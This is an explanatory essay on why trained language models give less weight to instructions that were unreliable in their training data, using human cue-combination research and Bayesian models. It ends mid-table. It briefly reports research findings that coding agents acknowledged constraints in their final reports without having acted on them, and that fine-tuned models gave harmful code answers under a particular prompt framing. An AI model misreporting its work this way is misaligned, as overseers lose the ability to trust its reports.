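# Why learned systems come to ignore instructions and constraints that were unreliable during training

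## How an instruction can count as evidence, and what makes it unreliable

Suppose a developer trains a large language model further on 20,000 questions and answers. Half of the questions carry the heading "Answer in one sentence". Under that heading, 9,000 answers are one sentence long and 1,000 run to several paragraphs, perhaps because someone pasted the heading onto a batch of old answers without reading them. Nearly all the questions without the heading have long answers. Later, a user types the same heading above a new question and wants a one-sentence answer. A model that has learned this data well will still assign roughly a 10% probability to a long answer, because that is how often long answers followed the heading in training.

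The heading is a constraint, an explicit statement in the input that limits what the output should be. Task descriptions are also constraints, as are the rules in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's messages). The heading is also a cue, a signal that carries information about the right response. Psychologists have found that when people combine cues of differing quality, such as sight and touch, they rely more on the more precise one. Something similar seems to happen in training, where a constraint that often failed to match the response ends up with less weight. A cue's weight is how far the output moves when that cue changes and everything else stays the same.

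Whether the user notices depends partly on how the software picks words. If it samples from the model's probabilities, about one answer in ten will be long. If it always picks the most probable next word, the user may not see a long answer until something else in the prompt, such as a complicated question, also makes one more likely.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue documents but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006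 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next, and it is what the developer in the example did. The procedure is still next-token prediction, but on pairs of instructions and responses, and only the response tokens count towards the penalty. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) states the objective formally. With x for an instruction and y for the response that goes with it, training looks for the values of the model's adjustable parameters θ that make this average penalty as small as possible:

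$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_{\theta}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here N is the number of examples, and the bar means "given". Nothing in this formula rewards following instructions. When a long answer follows the one-sentence heading, the long answer is the correct continuation, and the formula penalizes the model for any probability it put on a short one.

In preference tuning, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred one more probable. Often a separate "reward model" first learns from these comparisons how to score responses. Constraints can be unreliable here too. For example, judges may often prefer an answer that exceeds a length limit because the longer answer seemed more helpful.

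Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of judges. The model writes answers, the program checks them (for example, against the known solution to a maths problem), and training makes the answers that pass more likely. If the program checks only the final number, whether an answer follows a rule about length does not affect the reward.

These stages differ greatly in size. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that models can recover in later stages from some of the noise in fine-tuning, so a flaw in the fine-tuning data may not persist in the final model.

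### A demand to its author, a sign to the model

Calling an instruction evidence may seem odd, because an instruction such as "Answer in one sentence" is a demand, and demands are not true or false. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between a demand and a record with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is his. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes.

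An instruction works like the shopping list for the person who writes it, but more like the detective's notes for a model in supervised fine-tuning. The response is already in the data, and the heading helps the model predict it only to the extent that the two agree. The 1,000 long answers make the heading less useful for prediction, but no step of the procedure marks them as disobedience.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argued that predicting how a human-written passage continues requires modeling the writer's intentions. A page with "Answer in one sentence" at the top probably came from someone who wanted short answers, so short answers become more probable. Developers could make a rudimentary assistant out of a pretrained model just by showing it sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe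 this as conditioning the model "in the sense of probability distributions", meaning that the model still predicts text and the prompt changes which text is likely.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) formalized this idea in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* In their model, a task description has a reliability p, the probability that it is about the right task. If it is, the task lies close to the one described. Otherwise the description is irrelevant, and the task is whatever it would have been without one. For the heading, p is the probability that it applies to the answer beneath it, which is close to 0.9 in the developer's data. If a fifth of answers without the heading were short anyway, some of the matches would be accidental, and a 90% match rate would imply p = 0.875.

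Reliability differs from specificity, which is how much a description settles when it is right. "Be brief" is less specific than "Answer in one sentence" but may be just as reliable. With nothing else in the prompt, unreliability and vagueness can look identical. Nguyen and colleagues compare a very specific description that is wrong a tenth of the time with a vague one that is always right, choosing the vagueness so that each description alone is worth about 4.7 worked examples to the best possible predictor. Once the prompt also contains 100 worked examples, the specific description is worth a further 83.5 examples and the vague one less than half an example. The worked examples give evidence of whether the specific description applies, and when it does, the predictor can use all its detail, whereas the vague description has little detail to use.

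### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

People call training data "noisy" for several reasons, and these do not all have the same effect on the weight of an instruction.

The constraint does not match the response in the developer's data, where the heading stands above three paragraphs. From here on, "noise" means only this mismatch. It occurs in real data, though it is hard to tell how common it is. Glass and Miron (2026) found in *CompOrca* that 1.28% of 4.2 million instruction examples clearly failed to deliver what the user requested. Their count excludes answers that delivered the content but broke a rule about its form.

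A different developer might have headings full of typing errors ("Anser in one sentense") above answers that are all one sentence long. The heading's meaning still matches the answers, so it remains an excellent cue for any model that can decode it. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted and misspelled words in the instructions of about 123,000 examples, then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the result. The garbling mostly did no harm. The largest Llama model scored 78.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on garbled instructions alone, compared with 78.1% after training on clean ones.

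That result is weaker evidence about constraints than it seems. The exam measures correct answers, and a question followed by its options makes the task fairly obvious whatever the instruction looks like, as the researchers suspect. Some of their edits also changed what the instruction asked for. One replacement turned "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form" into a request for "a new, easier to understand it", dropping the length requirement. When Alajrami and colleagues made similar edits at test time, replacing or deleting key words, the model tended to get the answer wrong.

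Now suppose that the heading is always accurate but appears only above questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which almost anyone would answer in one sentence without being told. The heading is then redundant because the rest of the input already predicts the response. A model can fit such data perfectly without learning anything about the heading, and may then ignore it above a harder question. This behavior looks just like the effect of noise, although every training example was correct.

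In the last condition, the instruction makes a false statement about the situation. For example, the heading "The reader is on a small phone, so answer in one sentence" might appear where no such reader exists but every answer is one sentence long. The heading still predicts the length correctly every time, so training should teach the model to rely on it heavily, and experiments with untrue framings suggest that it does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, after fine-tuning on code with security holes that the prompts requested for educational purposes. The models gave harmless answers in standard tests, but harmful answers appeared when the test prompt had a similar educational framing.

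The effect of added text depends on whether it describes the response. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied training prompts that openly describe an unwanted behaviour, which can stop that behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. Prompts worked only if they mentioned the behaviour, and more accurate descriptions worked better. A placebo with very similar wording did not work. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the response implies about its author. Insecure code that nobody requested suggests malice, while the same code after an explicit request suggests only someone following instructions.

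### Ignoring, misunderstanding, forgetting and inability

Suppose a user gets three paragraphs after asking for a different number. The compliance rate, the share of outputs that satisfy a constraint, has gone down, but we can't tell why from the rate alone. Here, a model ignores a constraint when it gives the constraint little weight even though it can interpret it, still has it available and could satisfy it.

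A model that misunderstands a heading asking for one sentence might write one paragraph every time. It still gives the heading plenty of weight, since removing the heading would change the output. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists ambiguous prompts separately from failure to follow constraints, and warns that engineers often misdiagnose ambiguity as bad reasoning. Asking the model to restate the constraint is an easy first check, though not a conclusive one.

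A model is more likely to forget an instruction the further back it appears. For example, it might keep its answers to one sentence at the start of a conversation but drift forty messages later. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which adherence falls as the context gets longer and the instructions more complex. Repeating the instruction next to the latest question should help with forgetting, but it should help much less if the model learned to discount the instruction because similar ones were unreliable in training. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) formally treats an instruction copied above every example in a prompt as a single observation about the task, because its author chose it only once. Real models may not follow this logic exactly, but it leads to different predictions for forgetting and learned discounting.

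Inability to comply is easiest to rule out when a model is asked for a one-sentence answer and hardest when it is given a long professional task. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, addresses this problem by adding rules of conduct to tasks that a reference model could solve without them. The rules that models broke most often included those about what to say and how to format it. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 358 programming tasks with constraints such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best system tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the individual constraints, while five engineers who audited a sample judged 94% of the constraints feasible.

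Impossible constraints can hardly account for most of that gap, although constraints that are each feasible may still be hard to satisfy together. Zhu and colleagues labelled most failures as constraints that the agent missed or gave a low priority, but they say these labels describe the failures and don't identify their causes. Some agents acknowledged a constraint in their final report without having acted on it, which is hard to explain as misunderstanding.

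Even when a model does ignore an instruction, the cause may be something other than noise. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests requests that go against the habits of fine-tuning data, such as a request for code without comments. A model may fail these because the habit is strong, however reliable such instructions were in training. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this in models that control robots, some of which always pick up the same object, whichever one the instruction names. Its hypothesis is that the network carries one internal signal for the named object and another for the habitual one, and that the stronger signal controls the arm. If so, the network still represents the instruction when the robot picks up the wrong object, but the signal for the habitual object is stronger.

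### When the discount is right and when it is wrong

Giving an instruction less than full weight can be reasonable. An ideal observer, the predictor with the lowest expected error given the same information, would expect a short answer under the heading 90% of the time in the developer's data. The lower weight becomes a problem when the instructions become more reliable and the system doesn't adjust to them.

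Nguyen and colleagues showed this with small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained from scratch on a numerical task. The "description" was a set of numbers pointing towards the right answer, and it was relevant in 90% of training cases. On test data of the same kind, the networks came close to the ideal observer. The researchers then made every test description relevant. When the prompt held no worked examples, the networks' predictions moved only about 0.88 units for each unit the description moved, when they should have moved a full unit, and the networks got 60% of the ideal observer's benefit. Nothing in the prompt showed that the descriptions had become trustworthy. The opposite change, from descriptions that were always relevant in training to ones relevant 90% of the time in testing, reduced performance only slightly.

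The instruction "Answer in one sentence" is much like the instructions in that improved test set, since people who type it nearly always mean it. The 0.88 figure should not be applied to language models, which go through several stages of training and receive instructions from many sources. But the networks discounted instructions that were now always right because they had learned their task accurately.

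## How people weight sensory cues and learn which to trust

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has an exact formula for how much weight a person should give a cue, and decades of experiments on the weights people actually use. In the simplest case, a person estimates one quantity with two senses, such as the height of a block that she can both see and feel.

### The best weights for two cues

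Sight gives an estimate $x_V$ of the height, and touch gives an estimate $x_H$ (H for "haptic", meaning touch). If she judged the same block many times, her estimates by sight would scatter around the true height with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, and her estimates by touch with standard deviation $\sigma_H$. We assume that both senses are right on average and that their errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

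She can combine the two in a weighted average, $w x_V + (1-w) x_H$. Because the errors are independent, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = w^2\sigma_V^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_H^2$$

The variance is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when $w\sigma_V^2 = (1-w)\sigma_H^2$. Solving for w gives the visual weight:

$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}$$

A sensory cue's reliability is the inverse of its variance, and each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. If the errors are Gaussian, the weighted average of a visual and a haptic reading of an object's height is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the height that makes the two readings most probable. If the readings have variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$, the average has variance $\sigma_V^2\sigma_H^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_H^2)$, which is always lower than that of either cue alone.

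If the standard deviations are 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8. If the block looks 56 mm tall and feels 51 mm tall, the best estimate is 55 mm. If dimmer light raises the visual standard deviation to 4 mm, the weights reverse to 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for touch, and the same two readings give 52 mm. A plain average would be a poor choice in either light. In good light its variance is 1.25, compared with 1 for sight alone.

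However, small errors in the weights reduce precision only slightly. Giving sight a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 in good light raises the variance from 0.8 to 0.85. An experimenter who measures only precision can therefore easily miss such an error.

### Measuring the weights people use

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the formula in 2002 with four people who judged the height of a virtual ridge, on average 55 mm tall. The participants saw the ridge in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between thumb and index finger through two robotic devices that pushed back against their fingertips. The experimenters could therefore make the ridge look one height and feel another. They also varied how precise sight was by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels of noise from none to severe.

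Ernst and Banks measured each sense alone to get the predictions. On each trial, a person saw or felt two ridges, for one second each, and picked the taller. From these choices, Ernst and Banks calculated a discrimination threshold, roughly the difference in height that people judge correctly 84% of the time. The threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the sense's estimate, so it can replace σ in the formula. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch, and for sight it rose from 4% without noise to 20% at the highest noise level. With these thresholds, the formula gives a predicted visual weight of about 0.82 for the clean image and 0.15 for the noisiest one.

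Ernst and Banks tested those predictions in the conflict trials. People compared a ridge whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm with an ordinary ridge whose two heights agreed. Ernst and Banks varied the ordinary ridge's height to find the point at which the two ridges seemed equally tall. If a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems equal to an ordinary ridge of 57 mm, the perceived height is five-sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen height, so the visual weight is about 0.83.

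The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. People relied mostly on sight when the image was clean and mostly on touch when it was very noisy. They were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount, though with a clean image the formula predicts only a small drop in threshold, from 4% to 3.6%. Participants received no feedback, and when asked afterwards, none had noticed that the two heights sometimes disagreed, so they were probably not following a deliberate strategy.

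The sample was only four people, but the pattern also appears in other senses. Alais and Burr (2004), in *The ventriloquist effect results from near-optimal bimodal integration*, studied the illusion that makes a voice seem to come from a puppet's mouth. When the image was sharp, people located the sound where they saw the image. When it was severely blurred, the illusion reversed, and the sound determined where people saw the image. With moderate blur, the perceived position fell between the image and the sound. The usual earlier explanation of ventriloquism, that vision "captures" sound, can't account for the reversal.

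### Two ways to know how reliable a cue is

The formula assumes that the observer knows how reliable each cue is. In the ridge experiment, the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have judged the image's reliability in the one second they saw it. They could do this because the noise was visible as scatter in the dots.

Ernst and Banks suggested how a brain could do this without calculating a variance. In their proposal, each neuron in a population responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity around one height, and a noisy image produces a broad hump. Multiplying the pattern from sight by the pattern from touch, point by point, gives a new peak that lies closer to the sharper of the two. The weights therefore adjust whenever the signal changes. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that they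 need to adjust often, because the precision of sight varies with the size of the object and how a person views it.

Other cues look fine even when they are unreliable. A broken bathroom scale can show random numbers on a display as crisp as an accurate scale's. Its owner finds out only by comparing its readings with something else, such as the scale at the doctor's office. People have to learn how reliable such a cue is from its track record.

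A scale that always reads 2 kg too high is less of a problem, since the owner can subtract 2 kg and rely on the result. Only errors that vary from one reading to the next are a reason to trust it less. Likewise, if the heading "Answer in one sentence" always stood above long answers, it would predict their length very well.

### Learning from a track record

People change how much weight they give a cue after experiencing whether it is useful. Depth perception is a good test of this because several visual cues indicate an object's depth, including the texture and motion of its surface. Landy, Maloney and Young, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, found that depth judgements from these two cues fit a weighted average. Jacobs and Fine (1999), in *Experience-dependent integration of texture and motion cues to depth*, then investigated where the weights come from.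 They showed people simulated cylinders whose texture and motion could indicate different shapes, and made only one cue useful for the task. People came to rely on a cue more when it was informative than when it was irrelevant.

In a second experiment, one cue was informative for short cylinders and the other for tall ones. People learned to rely on the informative cue for each height. A third experiment used cylinders that leaned left or right, and people did not learn separate rules for the two directions. Jacobs and Fine suggest that the visual system tends to treat mirror images of a symmetrical object as the same thing. People can therefore learn to trust different cues in different situations, but some distinctions are much harder to learn than others.

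To learn which visual cues are reliable, people need something to compare them with. *Experience-dependent visual cue integration based on consistencies between visual and haptic percepts* (Atkins, Fiser and Jacobs, 2001) tested whether touch can serve this role. People looked at virtual objects and grasped them. During one kind of training, the felt shape agreed with the motion cue and was unrelated to the texture cue. During another, it agreed with the texture cue and was unrelated to the motion cue. People came to rely more on whichever visual cue had agreed with touch. They could also learn a different set of weights for each of two contexts in parallel. Atkins and colleagues conclude that people compare visual cues with touch involuntarily.

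Experience can turn a previously meaningless signal into a cue. In *Learning to integrate arbitrary signals from vision and touch*, Ernst (2007) trained 12 people for about an hour, over 500 trials, on squares whose brightness predicted their stiffness, although the two are normally unrelated. For some people brighter squares were always stiffer, and for others they were always softer.

Ernst tested for learning by measuring how well people could tell squares apart. Someone who has come to expect bright things to be stiff should tend to merge the two signals into one impression. If one square is slightly brighter but slightly softer than another, the differences should then partly cancel, making the squares harder to tell apart. On each test trial, people were given three squares and picked the odd one out. Before training, nine of the 12 had been about equally good at telling squares apart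 whether the differences fitted the trained relationship or went against it. Afterwards, these nine needed larger differences, on average, when the pair went against the relationship than when it fitted. Of all 12, 11 changed in the predicted direction, and nobody who was unaware of the experiment's purpose reported noticing the relationship.

Researchers call it cue recruitment when a new signal starts to change how something looks. In 2006, Haijiang, Saunders and colleagues published an experiment in which people watched a wire-frame cube that can appear to rotate either left or right. During training, depth information from the two eyes showed which way the cube was turning, and the whole cube drifted up or down depending on that direction. When the experimenters removed the depth information, people still tended to see the cube rotate in the direction that had matched its drift during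 training, even though moving up or down is not evidence about rotation in everyday life.

Past reliability also affects how much people trust a cue when they can see how reliable it is now. Beierholm, Rohe and colleagues (2020), in *Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty*, asked people to locate a burst of noise while ignoring a cloud of 20 dots, centred 5 degrees to the left or right of it. The horizontal spread of the cloud changed over time. At the same spread, people relied on the dots more while the cloud was widening than while it was narrowing, because the tighter clouds of a few seconds earlier still affected them. They were therefore not judging the cloud's reliability only from what was on the screen.

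A simple rule describes this well. Each new estimate of the noise, $\hat{u}_t$, mixes the evidence from the current cloud, $u_t$, with the previous estimate:

$$\hat{u}_t = (1-\gamma)\,u_t + \gamma\,\hat{u}_{t-1}$$

In four experiments, with 18 to 33 people in each, γ was typically between 0.23 and 0.33. At these values, a cloud from four or five seconds earlier counts about 5% as much as the current one. Beierholm and colleagues could not tell whether people use this rule or a more elaborate one that also tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Both rules fitted much better than a model with no memory.

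Their simulations also show that memory helps more when the current signal gives less information about its own reliability. With 20 dots, estimates of the noise from the current cloud alone were off by 21.7% on average, and the rule above reduced this error to 13.7%. With only five dots, the rule reduced the error from 46.8% to 29.5%.

### When two cues have different sources

The weighting formula also assumes that both cues come from the same source. If a dog barks on the left while a squirrel shakes a bush on the right, averaging the two positions gives a location where there is neither animal. In 2007, Konrad Körding and colleagues proposed that people first estimate how likely the two signals are to share a source, a step known as causal inference.

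In a simplified version, let d be the gap between the seen position $x_V$ and the heard position $x_A$. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a shared source before the observer knows the gap. Bayes' rule then gives the probability afterwards:

$$p = \frac{p_0\,f_1(d)}{p_0\,f_1(d) + (1-p_0)\,f_2(d)}$$

Here $f_1$ describes how likely each gap is if the source is shared, and $f_2$ how likely it is if the sources are separate. The best estimate of where the sound came from gives the combined position a share of p and the sound alone the rest:

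$$\hat{s}_A = p\,(w_V x_V + w_A x_A) + (1-p)\,x_A$$

Suppose that visual estimates of location have a standard deviation of 1 degree and auditory estimates 2 degrees, so an observer who fully combines them gives sight a weight of 0.8. Suppose also that the observer starts with a 50% probability that the two share a source, and that if they have separate sources, every gap up to 20 degrees in either direction is equally likely. When the estimates are 2 degrees apart, the probability of a shared source is about 83%, and the observer shifts the perceived location of the sound 1.3 degrees towards the visual estimate. When they are 8 degrees apart, the probability falls to about 1%, and the observer should shift the sound by less than a tenth of a degree, rather than the 6.4 degrees that fully combining them would produce. Sight loses nearly all its weight even though it is as precise as before,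 because the observer has concluded that the sight and sound have different sources.

Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, showed that how people combine what they see and feel depends on how close together the signals are. Hong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, varied the separation between flashes and sounds in space and time. As either separation grew, people reported a common source less often, and the flash pulled the perceived position of the sound less strongly towards it.

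A mismatched instruction is more like the squirrel than like a blurred image. When someone pastes "Answer in one sentence" above an old three-paragraph answer, the instruction is unrelated to that answer, not a slightly inaccurate measurement of its length. The probability that a constraint applies to its response therefore plays the same role as the probability of a shared source.

### Where people fall short of the ideal

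People don't always match the ideal observer. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements using familiar and newly learned cues* (2025), 30 people judged how heavy objects were. On average they did better with sight and touch together than with the better sense alone, but not as well as the standard formula predicts. Six did better with a single cue, which could be measurement noise or a real difference between people. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many such shortfalls in 2018, in cue combination and other perceptual decisions. Some are consistent biases. For example, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman's *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) cites experiments by Battaglia and colleagues in which people relied on vision more than the standard formula predicts.

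In defence of the ideal model, Alais and Burr (2019) argue that the senses must first calibrate each other, after which the formula describes their combination very well. New results also continue to support the model. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) had people judge the size of a disk held between two fingers, using the distance between the fingers and the way the disk's edge dents the skin. They compared the formula with a plain average and with a rule that uses only the better cue, and concluded that people combine the two cues optimally.

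Causal inference may also explain why people seem to combine cues suboptimally. Someone who doubts that a flash and a sound belong together will combine them only partly, which looks suboptimal if the experimenter assumes she believes they do. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a single model to each person's answers in five tasks, which included locating sounds, judging whether a sound or a flash came first, and deciding whether the two had a common source. Even so, for 11 of the 13 participants, the best model assumed that people misjudged their own precision in both space and time. When a flash accompanied the sound, the typical standard deviation of people's hearing was 15.6 degrees, but they acted as if it were 7.2.

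If sight had a standard deviation of 5 degrees and both cues certainly came from the same source, hearing should get a weight of 0.09, but a person who made this error and thought her hearing had a standard deviation of 7.2 degrees would give it 0.33. The comparison depends on people judging the precision of their sight correctly, which Hong and colleagues assumed but did not test. Still, their result suggests that a person can combine cues by a sensible rule and get the weights wrong because she misjudges how reliable the cues are.

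### Instructions seldom look unreliable

Ernst and Banks's participants could adjust their weights within a second because a blurred image looks different from a sharp one. The heading "Answer in one sentence" reads the same whether the answer beneath it is one sentence long or three paragraphs. Text can sometimes show signs of being unreliable, though. When Barua and colleagues replaced words at random in passages that contradicted a picture, models that take both text and images shifted towards the answer in the picture. An instruction can also be plainly out of place, such as a request for a translation above a page of arithmetic. But garbling is a poor guide to whether a constraint applies, since a heading pasted onto the wrong answers is usually spelled correctly.

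A learner therefore has to estimate the reliability of most instructions from their track record. Two developers might use the same heading in their training data, with answers that match it 99% of the time in one dataset and 60% of the time in the other. Because the heading is identical in both, any difference in the weight the two models learn to give it comes from the answers that followed it.

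## Why training on unreliable instructions lowers their weight

For a constraint that a response either satisfies or breaks, one line of algebra gives the effect of unreliable training data. Let p be the probability that the heading "Answer in one sentence" applies to the answer beneath it. When it applies, the answer is one sentence long. When it doesn't, the answer is one sentence long only as often as answers without a heading are, at a base rate of b. The share of one-sentence answers under the heading is then

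$$q = p + (1-p)\,b$$

If p is 0.9 and a tenth of answers would be one sentence long anyway, q is 0.91.

### The compliance rate that minimizes the penalty

Fine-tuning pushes the model's own rate of short answers towards q. If the model gives a short answer the probability $\hat{q}$, its average penalty under the heading is

$$-q\log\hat{q} - (1-q)\log(1-\hat{q})$$

The slope of this penalty is zero where $q/\hat{q} = (1-q)/(1-\hat{q})$, which happens only when $\hat{q} = q$. A model that gave short answers a probability of 99% would have a slightly lower penalty on the 91% of examples with short answers, but a much higher penalty on the other 9%. Its average penalty would be 0.42, compared with 0.30 at a probability of 91%, so further training would lower the probability toward 91%.

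Adding the heading to a question therefore raises the probability of a short answer from 0.1 to 0.91, while a perfectly reliable heading would raise it to 1. In general, the rise is p(1 − b), which is p times the rise from a perfectly reliable heading, so a heading that applies 90% of the time gets 90% of the full weight.

This result assumes that the model has enough data to learn the rate and doesn't memorize which questions had long answers. It also assumes that nothing else in the input shows which headings are misplaced. If all the misplaced headings were above questions about tax law, a good learner would discount the heading only for those questions.

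### Several constraints at once

A system prompt often contains several rules, and a response that breaks one of them may be useless. If a prompt has five rules, each with p = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the model follows each one 91% of the time. If different people added the rules to the training data and made their mistakes independently, the model follows all five 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% of the time. If instead the company sometimes attached last year's system prompt to this year's responses, either all five rules apply or none do, and the model follows all five about 90% of the time. Testing one rule at a time would show 91% compliance in both cases.

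Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how often 15 models met each constraint in a prompt and how often they met all of them. Each prompt asked for a text under one to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked every constraint. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067.

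The gap between satisfying individual constraints and satisfying complete prompts varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% of individual constraints but only 12.4% of complete prompts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of constraints and 39.4% of complete prompts. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures coincide in the same prompts. Inability probably accounts for many of the failures themselves, because avoiding a letter throughout an essay is hard.

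### How choosing the likeliest word hides the discount

The 91% rate is visible only if the software samples from the model's probabilities. After the first sentence under the heading, the model can stop or begin a second. If stopping has a probability of 91%, software that always picks the most likely option stops every time.

With b = 0.1, stopping remains the more likely option until p falls below 0.44. A heading that was wrong for half of the training examples would therefore produce the same perfect compliance as one that was always right. Vasileva always took the most likely token, so her tests would seldom have revealed a moderate discount.

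But the discount makes the model easier to sway. For example, an answer might begin "There are several reasons for this", a sentence 20 times as common at the start of long answers as in one-sentence answers. Before that sentence, the odds of a short answer were about 10 to 1. Afterwards they are about 1 to 2, and the model carries on writing. If the heading had been 99% reliable in training, the odds would have started at 110 to 1 and fallen to about 5.5 to 1, and the model would have stopped.

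### The best use of a description that may not apply

Many instructions shift a response by degrees instead of being simply met or broken. Nguyen and colleagues worked out this case for a numerical task. A rule multiplies each of d input numbers by a coefficient and adds the results to produce an output. The predictor has to find the coefficients. Worked examples show inputs with their outputs, and each output includes random noise with variance 1. Without other information, each coefficient comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau_0^2$.

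A description supplies a guess for every coefficient. It is relevant with probability p, in which case the true coefficients scatter around the guesses with a small variance $\tau^2$. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, it belongs to some other task and its guesses are unrelated to the true coefficients. The description's precision, $c = 1/\tau^2$, measures how specific it is.

If the description gives 3 as a guess for a coefficient and there are no worked examples, the true value is about 3 with probability p and otherwise averages 0. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two cases weighted by probability, which is 3p, or 2.7 when p = 0.9. The best predictor therefore multiplies every guess by p, just as an unreliable heading loses a share of its effect on a short answer.

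The same reduction in weight has different effects in the two settings. A model that samples text under the heading follows it completely nine times in ten and ignores it otherwise. The numerical predictor always outputs 2.7, a compromise that is slightly too low, on average, when the description applies and much too high when it doesn't.

Some error remains however precise the description is. Nguyen and colleagues show that without worked examples the best predictor's expected error is

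$$\left[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + p^2\,\tau^2\right]d$$

As the description becomes more specific, $\tau^2$ and the second term approach zero, but the first term does not change. With five coefficients, $\tau_0^2 = 10$ and $p = 0.9$, the error without a description is 50, and even a perfectly specific description can't reduce it below 9.5.

To put a value on a description, the researchers count how many worked examples would reduce the error as much. When little is known in advance, each of the first d examples settles roughly one direction among the d unknowns and removes about $\tau_0^2$ of error. A description that removes at most a share p² of the total error is therefore worth at most about p²d examples, or 4.05 when p = 0.9 and d = 5. (With $\tau_0^2 = 10$, the exact ceiling is about 4.7.)

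Because of this ceiling, extra detail adds little value to an unreliable description. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 increases the value of a fully reliable description from 5.9 examples to 106, but it increases the value of a description that applies 90% of the time only from 4.1 examples to 4.7.

The square in p²d arises because the predictor isn't told when the description applies. If it were, it would use the relevant descriptions fully and ignore the rest, and its ceiling would be pd, or 4.5 examples. The formula p²d is specific to this task, but any mixture of this kind has a limit, whatever the shape of the distributions. Without examples, the squared error is at least 1 − p times what it would be with no description.

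### How worked examples restore the value

Worked examples let the predictor check the description. In one version of the task, there is one unknown coefficient and the input is 1. The description guesses that the coefficient is 3, with a precision of 100, and has a 90% chance of being relevant. If the first example has an output of 3.2, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 98%, because an output so close to 3 would be a coincidence if the description were about another task. If the output is −1, the chance falls to about 1%.

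The predictor then takes a weighted average of two answers. For the first, it treats the description as relevant and combines it with the examples by the inverse-variance rule. For the second, it uses the examples alone. The probability that the description is relevant determines the weights, just as the probability of a shared source did for a flash and a sound.

With five coefficients, the recovery takes a few examples to begin. A description with a precision of 100 and p = 0.9 is worth 4.7 examples at the start, 4.6 after three examples, 6.7 after five, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100. The recovery starts slowly because most of the remaining error comes from tasks to which the description doesn't apply. In those tasks, learning that the description is wrong doesn't reveal the right coefficients, which the predictor needs about five examples to find.

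Even with unlimited examples, the description doesn't regain its full value, because it adds precision only when it is relevant. Its value levels off at about 90 examples, compared with 100 for a description that always applies.

This suggests adding a few examples to the prompt alongside any instruction that the model may have learned to discount. Examples that match the instruction are evidence that it applies this time.

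### Networks that learned the discount

All this describes an ideal predictor that knows p. The small Transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained had to learn p from their data. Each network had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on about 41 million prompts, half of them without a description. When a prompt had a description, the network received the description's guesses but no information about how precise or reliable they were. In the paper's tests of pretrained language models, the prompt included the reliability.

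The researchers trained three networks at each of three reliabilities, all with five coefficients and a precision of 10. They then tested every network on descriptions that were always relevant and on ones that were relevant 90% of the time. The table gives the results for tests without worked examples. The weight is how far the network's prediction moved for each unit that the description moved. The value of the description is again measured in worked examples.

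| Descriptions relevant in training | Weight | Value when all test descriptions are relevant | Value when 90% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
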